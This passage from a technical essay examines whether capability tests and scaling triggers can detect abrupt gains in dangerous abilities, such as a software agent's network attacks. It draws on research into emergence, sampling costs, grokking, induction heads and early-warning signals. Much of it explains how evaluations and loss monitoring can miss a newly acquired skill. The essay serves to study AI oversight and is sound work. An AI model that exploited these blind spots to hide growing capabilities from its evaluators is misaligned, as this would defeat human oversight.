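| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first forecast in the last column was off by 0.05% of the true value, the figure given in the paper's abstract. The other three were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. These are good results, but the forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model was 1.6 times the size of the next one down and used about 2.6 times the compute, since the training data grew in proportion. It still failed about 94% of the time on its best task, so the forecasts stop before the steep part of the curve.

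Stopping at the first success also exaggerates low pass rates. When the true rate is 1%, the average value of 1/K is about 4.7%, and waiting for a second success still gives an average estimate of about 1.9%. Forecasts can remain partly reliable because the estimates for every model in the series have the same kind of bias. An operator who compares a measured rate with a danger threshold would have to correct for the bias, for example by stopping after r successes, where r is at least 2, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1).

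The results were more worrying on eight BIG-bench tasks that test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, pass rates rose faster than the straight line, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to the five accelerating tasks afterwards but did not predict the results.

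They also proved that a chain of steps can't explain the acceleration if each step follows the straight line. The easy steps improve first and the hardest one eventually determines the rate of improvement, so growth slows relative to the line. They suggest instead that a network may contain several circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation) that can solve the same task. A circuit that is weak in small models but improves quickly could produce most of the successes in larger ones. Their only evidence is that a curve with two circuits fits better, as a curve with more adjustable constants usually will. But if they are right, measuring today's pass rate more precisely won't help much, because the software agent could have a second way of attacking networks that produces almost none of its successes now but will soon produce most of them.

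### What it costs to see a rare success

Suppose the agent completes the attack with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and for a 95% chance of at least one success this has to be 0.05 or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a 1% pass rate the formula gives 298.1, so testers need 299 attempts. For a 0.1% rate it gives 2,994.2, so they need 2,995.

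Sampling thousands of short answers from a small model is fairly cheap, but a network attack may take hours, and testers have to restore the practice network after every attempt. The table uses illustrative assumptions: an attempt takes eight hours and costs $50, and testers can run 100 at once.

| Pass rate | Attempts needed | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1,450 | 8 hours |
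| 1% | 299 | $14,950 | 1 day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $149,750 | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $1.5 million | 100 days |

A large developer could run the testing in the third row for an important assessment, but not every night. Most assessments will be much smaller, so their clean results will be weaker evidence. If testers see no success in 100 attempts, they can rule out only pass rates above about 3%.

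Detecting a change in an ability is harder than detecting that the ability exists. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 23,500 attempts at each of two assessments. Starting the agent separately at each step of the attack takes far fewer attempts, but testers would again need a list of steps.

### Thresholds in pre-training loss

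Another approach replaces model size with *pre-training loss*, a model's average prediction error on the large body of text it first learns from. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

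Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school maths problems).

Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they scored the exam questions by the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives all four options equal probability. The models could have made that early improvement just by becoming less confident in their guesses, which is another way a continuous metric can move without any gain in ability.

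A developer who knows the loss threshold can estimate which future model will cross it, because loss falls predictably with size and data. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it, so their method gives no warning before the first model acquires a dangerous capability. Four benchmarks shared a threshold, but that is weak evidence that network attacks would share it too.

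The shape of the curve is more encouraging for a trigger, because scores climb gradually once loss passes the threshold, so the L in the trigger condition is finite. But early assessments, made on the flat part of the curve, would estimate L as close to zero and so underestimate it even more than in the 20-step attack.

### Bringing the gain forward by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to locate the threshold before any model had crossed it. They noticed that fine-tuning on a task lets a weaker model beat chance, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further towards weak models. Their procedure works backwards from this:

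1. Take several checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a model that still performs at chance.
2. Fine-tune each one on different amounts D of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
3. Fit a curve that stays flat until loss falls to a threshold E(D), then rises in a straight line. The threshold follows E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants estimated from the results.
4. Extend E(D) down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

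They fitted the curves to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). They then withheld the stronger checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method could forecast. The limit was 4.3 times the compute on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

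These distances can be compared with the trigger steps in the published policies if pre-training compute is a fair stand-in for effective compute. A reach of 4.3 times would just cover Anthropic's former fourfold step but not Google DeepMind's sixfold one, and a reach of 1.9 times would cover neither. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts, which spanned a thousandfold gap in compute but were for tasks where the smaller models had already begun to improve.

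The larger OpenLLaMA models already existed when Snell and colleagues tested the method, so the thresholds they recovered were known. They forecast an unknown threshold only once, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that the gain would most likely begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to test the prediction. The gap between 70 and 325 billion parameters corresponded to only 0.15 nats, so at that scale a forecast could be within the 0.1-nat tolerance and still be wrong about model size by more than a factor of two.

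To use this method for network attacks, a developer would have to collect examples of successful attacks and train models on them. The developer could do this in a secure laboratory, and it would also help show what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning. However, Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective when an agent has to combine many skills. The method also forecasts where improvement begins, but the operator needs to know when capability will reach the danger line.

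### How often there is a trend to extend

Extrapolation requires some quantity to change regularly from one model to the next. The finding that only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly suggests that such regularity is far from guaranteed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* sorts the other 28 into tasks with sudden gains, tasks on which better models did worse, and tasks whose scores rose and fell, were very noisy or had no clear trend. Any of these patterns would spoil a straight-line forecast, but only a sudden gain would resemble the jump that defeats a trigger.

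The same task can also change category between studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another. The two sets differed in the number of answer options, among other things. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data appeared better. An operator who monitors loss would have to choose that text without knowing which choice best tracks capability in network attacks.

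Some of the irregularity may come from poor tuning of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves for pre-training loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on models of up to 268 million. The results depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not estimate a reliable trend. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could fit it accurately. So a failed forecast from a few poorly tuned small models isn't strong evidence that a gain was unpredictable. But they were predicting loss, which is easier to predict than capabilities, and they still found that small errors compound in extrapolation.

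### Identical training runs that split

Most graphs of performance against model size show a single training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models at each size with different *seeds*, the numbers that determine a network's random starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded.

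As models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose fairly smoothly, except for one sharp step between two and three layers, but the most common score jumped from low to high. In a hypothetical case where successful runs score 90 and failed runs score 0, the average is 90 times the share of runs that succeed, so it rises steadily with that share, while the most common score jumps from 0 to 90 once more than half of runs succeed.

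| Relative size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | One run at each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 36 | 0 | 90 |
| 8 | 70% | 63 | 90 | 90 |
| 16 | 90% | 81 | 90 | 90 |

A model of relative size 2 has a 30% chance of scoring 90, which would be 40 points above a danger line set at 50. A forecast of the average score would put the model at 27, or 23 points below the line, even though no run ever scores 27. An operator has only one system, so the useful forecast is the probability of success together with the score of a successful run.

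Estimating that probability takes many runs. By the earlier formula, if 10% of runs acquire an ability, a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Zhao and colleagues note that this many runs would be prohibitively expensive for large models.

They also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the split. When they scored each addition by its worst token loss, a continuous metric, the two groups remained. They then took a language model with 500 million parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the 80 runs split into two groups, including under a continuous metric, but their training losses formed a single smooth peak.

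This is close to a pure case of a jump that defeats a trigger, because an operator tracking training loss could not have told which group a run belonged to. The ability was modest, though. The failed runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in multiple-choice format, and many of the successful runs scored only around chance. The experiment shows that a split can occur in a pretrained model, but not that it occurs for complex skills in the largest models.

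Averages don't always change smoothly either. In a test of English grammar, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of training sentences that encourage the correct rule. The average score over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80% when that share reached 10%.

Testers can find out directly which group a finished model belongs to, so the seed is no longer a source of uncertainty. But every new round of fine-tuning adds randomness. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of the training data contributed about as much to variation as the starting values. So if the developer fine-tunes the software agent twice with the same recipe, a clean result on one version is weaker evidence about the other than it seems.

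### From model size to one system over time

Evidence about model size applies best to a model still in pre-training, because following one model through training is much like comparing models of increasing size. In Du and colleagues' experiments, checkpoints from a single run fell on the same curve of score against loss as models of other sizes. Snell and colleagues relied on a similar pattern when they used checkpoints in place of separately trained models.

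The timing is still partly random. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, every run at the two largest sizes succeeded by the end of training, while some smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers tested single prompts, so an average over many prompts might rise more gradually. Even so, a model's size would have given an operator only a rough idea of when the ability would arrive. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*,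 reports predicting the timing for individual runs of small models, but only for abilities with a known precursor.

After release, the connection between size and time becomes much weaker, because fine-tuning changes the training data on which the link between loss and ability depends. In Snell's experiments, a few hundred fine-tuning examples could make a model succeed at a task while its recorded pre-training loss stayed the same. If an operator monitored that loss, the agent could gain the ability without the loss changing. Saved notes and new tools don't alter the underlying network, so they wouldn't change its loss even if the operator measured it again.

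Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it tests the complete agent, including its notes and tools. If the danger threshold is a 10% completion rate, testers could see the rate pass 0.1% and then 1% first, unless it rises from below 0.1% to 10% between two assessments. They would have to restore the same saved copy of the agent before every attempt. Otherwise the agent could use notes from earlier attempts, and the attempts would not be independent.

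## Abrupt learning within a single training run

In experiments that follow one network through training, some changes are very sharp. Many of these networks are small enough for researchers to examine their internals and work out what was happening before the change.

### Learning that arrives long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) ran the original grokking experiments, reported in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on half of the table's 9,312 entries and tested it on the other half.

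Accuracy on the training half was close to 100% after fewer than 1,000 training steps (a step is one update of the parameters). Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million steps to get close to 100%. A continuous metric such as loss would have been misleading, because loss on the unseen half rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it fell. An operator who tracked it would have concluded that the network was getting worse at division.

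Whether this counts as sudden depends on how time is measured. Graphs of grokking often have a logarithmic time axis, which makes the climb look almost vertical. But the climb took several times as many training steps as the wait before it. An operator who tested division itself every 10,000 steps would probably have had plenty of notice, while one who tested something else would have had none.

When the network generalises also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another table, which combined ways of shuffling five objects, the network trained on 25–30% of the entries, and removing one percentage point of data in that range lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared. On one of the more complicated operations, the network never generalised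 within the steps allowed, even with 95% of the table. A long flat stretch is therefore not always followed by a rise.

### What changes during the plateau

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that had grokked addition modulo 113, to find out what happens during the wait between memorising and generalising. The network, a one-layer transformer, was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these quickly, but its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

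The network had learned to add by rotation. It turned each number into an angle on a circle, combined the two angles, and gave every possible answer c a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where a and b are the numbers to add, each α is a constant, and k takes five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) that the researchers call *key frequencies*. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. For a wrong answer the five cosines disagree and partly cancel, so the right answer gets the highest score. When the researchers removed the key frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, it improved slightly.

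With this knowledge they could define two *progress measures*, continuous quantities that track a mechanism while it forms:

- *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output. It falls as rotation starts to work.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to depend on rotation, instead of memory, for sums it has already seen.

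| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rotation circuit formed well before accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues attribute the sequence to *weight decay*, a constant pressure during training that pushes parameters towards zero. Rotation fits the data with smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards rotation and then removes the memorised answers, which is when accuracy jumps. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. But the division network that Power and colleagues trained for a million steps generalised without it, so weight decay can't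 be the whole explanation.

Nobody could have used these two measures during the run, because the researchers got the key frequencies from the finished network. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically analyse the completed mechanism first, then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Had the measures been available during the run, an operator would have had up to 8,000 epochs of notice before the visible change began at epoch 9,400. But even with them, Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when accuracy would rise, which limits the measures' use as alarms.

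One quantity they tracked, the sum of the squared parameters, could be measured without knowing the algorithm, and it fell smoothly throughout circuit formation. But an operator couldn't have used it to tell which ability was forming, or whether any was.

A plateau can occur without memorisation. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks fresh examples at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. In one version, each example was a string of 50 plus and minus ones, and the right answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn which three. Partial knowledge didn't help, because a rule that uses two of the right positions and one wrong one does no better than a coin toss. Loss and accuracy both stayed flat for a long time, then improved rapidly. Switching to a continuous metric, which smoothed GPT-3's arithmetic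 scores, doesn't remove this jump.

Barak and colleagues found that the network makes gradual progress while its accuracy is still at chance. They showed mathematically that, in many such networks, the training signal already differs slightly between the relevant and irrelevant positions at the start. Training then amplifies the relevant ones little by little. They could see this in the parameters, which moved further from their starting values before accuracy improved. If the network were instead searching at random for the right positions, a few runs should succeed early. None did in a million trials, and the time to success depended mainly on the network's random starting values.

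For an idealised network, they also proved how lopsided the timing is. Let T(ε) be the time at which the error rate first falls to ε, n the length of the string, and k the number of positions that matter, with k at least 3. Then

$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)} \ge 1 - O\left(\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{1-k/2}\right)$$

An error rate of 50% is pure guessing, so T(0.49) is when the network first does slightly better than chance. With k = 4, the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so as strings get longer, the plateau takes up almost the whole run and the time from the first visible improvement to a perfect score approaches zero as a share of the run.

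The plateau also depends on the network. Two of the designs tested had error that fell steadily from the start on the same task. Both had at least 100 units, each of which raised its input to a fixed power.

### Whether grokking is a phase transition

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, by analogy with freezing water. Nanda and colleagues argue that the circuit builds up gradually, so the shift isn't really sudden. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel take the physics more literally. In their theory, as summarised by Hong and Hong (2025) in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, memorising and generalising are two competing states. The network switches when generalising becomes more stable, much as water freezes when ice becomes more stable than liquid.

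Physicists distinguish a true transition from a steep but smooth change, called a *crossover*, by studying systems of increasing size, because only a true transition keeps getting sharper as the system grows. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition, taking size to be p, the number at which addition wraps round. For each p, they trained networks on various fractions of the addition table, using 50 seeds per setting. They then measured how far each network's internal activity had concentrated in a few directions, which indicates organised structure.

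The change from unorganised to organised networks became steeper as p grew. The curves for different sizes of a statistic based on the spread between seeds also crossed at nearly the same training fraction, about 39% of the table in a broad sweep and 42% in a finer one. The researchers then measured the peak variation between seeds, which should keep growing as a power of p in a transition but level off in a crossover. They modelled the levelling off as 1 − e^(−bp), with b a constant.

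The power law fitted better by 16.8 points of AIC, a standard score for comparing statistical models. That corresponds to odds of roughly 4,400 to 1, which is strong evidence against this crossover formula, but the comparison covers only six sizes, up to p = 397, and a curve can level off in other ways. Bi and colleagues also couldn't determine the type of transition. One statistic suggested an abrupt switch like melting, but the networks near the boundary did not separate into the two groups expected from such a switch.

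They varied the amount of training data and examined networks late in training, so the sharp boundary they found separates training sets rather than moments within a run. A circuit can therefore build up gradually over thousands of epochs, as Nanda and colleagues found, even if a sharp boundary in the amount of data determines whether it forms. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) adds that the delay in the original experiments was most pronounced near such a boundary. If a developer's fine-tuning data put a network close to one, a few more examples could determine whether an ability appears, and it might appear only after a long period in which tests don't detect it.

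It's unclear how often grokking happens outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was fairly weak and required a slightly unusual set-up. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can also induce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the initial parameters. The classic experiments made many passes through small datasets. Repeated fine-tuning on a few hundred job records resembles that more than pre-training does, though the experiments didn't test such fine-tuning.

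### Jumps while a language model trains

Language models also learn some abilities abruptly, and when they do, their predictions on the training text suddenly improve too. In grokking, by contrast, training loss is already low when accuracy on unseen data rises.

An early and well-documented case is the formation of *induction heads*. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from for each token. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely to be predicted next. This normally takes two heads in different layers. One records which token came before each token, and the other uses these records to find the match.

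In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training.

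Several experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. One-layer models, which can't normally form these heads, never improved much. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the heads from small models took away much of the ability. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational and comes from only about 15 points in training.

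This change was large enough to appear as a small bump in total training loss, which is probably unusual. Total loss averages over many thousands of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues point out that the effect of learning an ability such as arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. Even this bump was a net effect, because the models got better at predicting repeated phrases but worse at places where a text departed from its earlier pattern, such as the first mention of "Mrs Potter" after two of "Mrs Dursley".

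Baherwani and colleagues looked for jumps in narrower abilities, using the Pythia training runs described earlier. Besides copying a repeated sequence, the models had to complete a word that had already appeared, continue a numbered list, and identify who received something in a sentence. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability. On these tasks too, the timing varied between seeds and the probability of the correct token rose abruptly. Since probability is a continuous metric, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

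They then compared the last checkpoint before each jump with the first one after it. For a given prompt, they recorded which tokens each attention head attended to in the later checkpoint, then imposed those patterns on the earlier checkpoint without changing its parameters. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest effect gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's ability. The effect was spread over several heads. Copying, for example, needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the text to copy.

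So before the jump, the model already had most of what the task required except the right attention patterns. An ordinary test would have shown almost no ability, which would have suggested a large safety margin, even though a small internal change was enough to produce the ability. But testers couldn't have used the transplant as a warning, because the patterns came from the later checkpoint.

Pythia's checkpoints put an upper limit on how long each of these jumps took, but they can't show that any of them was instantaneous. After step 512, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is 0.7% of the full run and roughly 2 billion tokens, so a rise that took one step would look the same as one that took 900. Induction heads formed over a window of about 2.5 billion tokens, and a change almost that slow could fit between two neighbouring checkpoints. Any of these rises would look sudden to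 an operator who tested every 5,000 steps, but testing every 50 steps might show the rise as it happened.

The flat part of the curve may also contain some warning. A probability that rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has grown a hundredfold but still looks like zero on an ordinary graph. Tracking its logarithm would reveal any such rise, just as repeated sampling can reveal rare successes.

Performance also jumped at different times for different prompts testing the same task. In the 410-million-parameter models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the most important heads for pairs of copying prompts. On average, 23% of the heads in each pair's combined set were important for both prompts, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. This suggests that the prompts depended partly on the same mechanism. An operator who tests many versions of a task may therefore see a few succeed before the rest.

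To study why attention patterns take so long to form, the researchers trained small transformers on puzzles with known solutions. In one puzzle, every output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, much as in the task Barak and colleagues used. Total loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped when the network learned to compute a particular output bit. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct positions, the network learned almost immediately.

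In another puzzle, the plateau lengthened as the input grew, even though the underlying rule stayed the same. At the longest setting, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. The same bias towards the correct positions removed this plateau too.

Earlier training on unrelated data can also change the timing. In one experiment, researchers trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences, including a formal language of nested brackets, before training them on ordinary text. These models learned to repeat a phrase from context earlier than models that started with text, but they did not consistently learn to continue a list earlier. With only four seeds, this is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to think that training unrelated to a dangerous skill might change when that skill appears.

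All of these abilities are elementary, and the largest model has less than half a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way. An attack on a network combines many abilities, which a model might acquire at different times, making the overall improvement more gradual. But if the agent lacks only one of them, acquiring it could abruptly make the whole attack possible, as with the missing step in the 20-step attack.

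### Smooth averages over abrupt skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for why total loss falls so smoothly even if models learn many skills abruptly. They suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, which they call *quanta*. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

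Suppose that a share p_k of tokens call for the skill ranked k, where p_k = c·k^−(1+α) and both c and α are positive constants. Lacking a skill adds Δ to the loss on each token that calls for it. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

$$L(n) = L_\infty + \Delta \sum_{k>n} p_k \approx L_\infty + \frac{c\,\Delta}{\alpha}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

where L∞ is the loss of a network that has every skill. The result is a smooth power law in n, even though each skill arrives all at once.

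The table uses invented values, with α = 1, c = 0.61 and Δ = 2 nats.

| Rank of skill | Share of tokens that call for it | Fall in average loss when the network learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1.2 nats |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.012 nats |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.00012 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.00006% | 0.0000012 nats |

Induction heads presumably belong near the top of such a ranking, since repeated phrases are common in text. The ability to exploit an obscure flaw in network software would be much further down, and an operator monitoring average loss would not notice when the model acquired it.

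The evidence for this model is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on artificial datasets. They also used a language model's gradients (the signals that adjust parameters during training) to sort its behaviour into candidate skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law with about the right exponent. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models abruptly learned one of these candidate skills, continuing numbered lists.

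Other work also shows signs of hidden jumps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden in the average. It cautions that a jump on a task may not reflect a single skill, because several partial skills may arrive together. Hong and Hong report that a 3.6-million-parameter model switched abruptly from producing fragments to whole words with no visible sign in its loss curves, but they studied only this one small model, trained on Shakespeare.

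*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. In the quanta model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which finishing one skill can set off the learning of the next. When a skill is learned then depends on what the network has already learned, so an operator couldn't predict it from the skill's frequency alone.

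Frequency matters for an agent because its training data keep changing. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the quanta model, notes that repeated passes over the same text don't create new rare skills. New text can create them, however. A certain networking skill might be needed once in ten million tokens of web text but once in a thousand tokens of the software agent's own job records. Fine-tuning on those records would move the skill far up the order.

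The same averaging weakens a trigger based on test scores. Suppose the agent's standard programming test has 1,000 problems, and five of them involve building malformed network packets, a skill that would also help in an attack. After a round of fine-tuning, the agent's success rate on those five goes from 0 to 100%, and nothing else changes. Its overall score rises by 5/1,000, or 0.5 percentage points. If the score was about 60%, its sampling error (the typical error from testing a limited number of problems) is

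$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 points, three times the size of the change. A trigger set at 5 points would fire only after the agent had gained ten skills like this one. If the operator drew new problems for every check, each check would need about 77,000 of them before a 0.5-point rise was even twice its own sampling error.

Using the same 1,000 problems every time removes chance differences between problem sets and lets the operator compare results problem by problem. Five related problems that go from failure to success together are much easier to notice than a 0.5-point rise in the average.

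If the operator divides the test into 200 groups of five problems, some groups' results will change by chance. As a pessimistic case, suppose the agent has an independent 60% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. A given group then goes from all wrong to all right between two checks with probability 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁵, or about 0.0008. Across 200 groups, that would happen about once in every six checks. If the agent attempts each problem twice at each check, and the operator reacts only when all ten attempts in a group go from wrong to right, the operator would react to a chance result about once in 8,000 checks.

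Tracking groups separately can reveal a new skill only if the test includes problems that require it. If the test had left out those five, the agent's results on the other 995 would have stayed the same, and no analysis of them could have revealed the skill.

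## Early-warning signals and their false alarms

A change inside the network might reveal a new skill even if no test problem requires that skill. Nanda and colleagues found such changes in a network learning addition, but only after working out the finished network's algorithm. In 2026, several researchers proposed signals that don't depend on knowing the algorithm. They mostly tested them on grokking, where a long plateau leaves plenty of time for a warning. A usable signal must appear early enough for people to respond, and must not appear in networks that never acquire the ability. The researchers reported lead times in detail but said much less about false alarms.

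### Applying two updates in both orders

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the result of training depends on the order of the updates. Each update uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data. The measurement has four steps:

1. Save the network's current parameters, θ.
2. Update them on mini-batch A and then on mini-batch B, which gives θ_AB.
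3. Go back to θ and update on B first and then on A, which gives θ_BA.
4. Divide the distance between the two results by the lengths of the individual steps.

The result is the *commutator defect*:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\|\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta\, g_A\| \cdot \|\eta\, g_B\|}$$

Here η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two mini-batches at θ. If a step on one batch leaves the gradient on the other unchanged, the order of the steps makes no difference and the defect is zero. A large defect means the loss surface is strongly curved, so the first step changes the direction of the second. Xu measured the defect every 100 to 500 training steps on five pairs of mini-batches. The alarm went off when the median was more than ten times its early value and above 20.

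The SCAN task was to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The Dyck task was to give the nesting depth at each position in a string of brackets. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of those 12, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and never went off in the twelfth. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, with lead times of 200 to 65,000 steps in the run-by-run results.

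The defect probably reflects something that matters for learning. Networks grokked sooner on both tasks when Xu added noise that increased the defect, and they grokked later or not at all when Xu suppressed the related part of the gradient. But increasing the defect had no effect in Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments.

The long lead times are of limited use because an operator can't tell from the alarm when the ability will arrive. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one network grokked 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500 steps later. On SCAN, the alarm always came within the first 3,000 steps, so a long lead time mostly means the network was slow to grok.

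Xu fitted a power law in which lead time grows faster than the total time to grokking. For SCAN, the lead time is 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks. This formula puts the alarm before the start of training for any t above about 39,000, and the slowest SCAN run took 115,000 steps.

The lead times also depend on a strict definition of arrival, which requires accuracy of at least 98% at three checks in a row. One Dyck network first passed 98% at step 900, when the alarm went off, but didn't hold that level until step 11,900, so Xu counts a lead of 11,000 steps. In a separate analysis, Xu dated arrival from the first check with accuracy of at least 95%. For three Dyck runs in both analyses, the average lead fell from about 4,700 steps to 800. The shorter lead is the relevant one if a dangerous ability can do harm the first time it works.

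Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the runs grokked, and doesn't show whether the alarm went off. It may have, because Xu cites earlier arithmetic runs in which curvature grew 30- to 50-fold without grokking, well above the tenfold growth that is one condition of the alarm rule.

### Signals from activity and gradients

Other researchers looked for structure in the network's internal activity. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, recorded activity just before the output layer on 512 training examples. They then measured how evenly its variation was spread over the d possible directions:

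$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log d}$$

where p_k is the share of the variation in direction k. This *spectral entropy* is 1 when the variation is perfectly even and 0 when it all lies in one direction. It falls as the network's activity becomes more organised.

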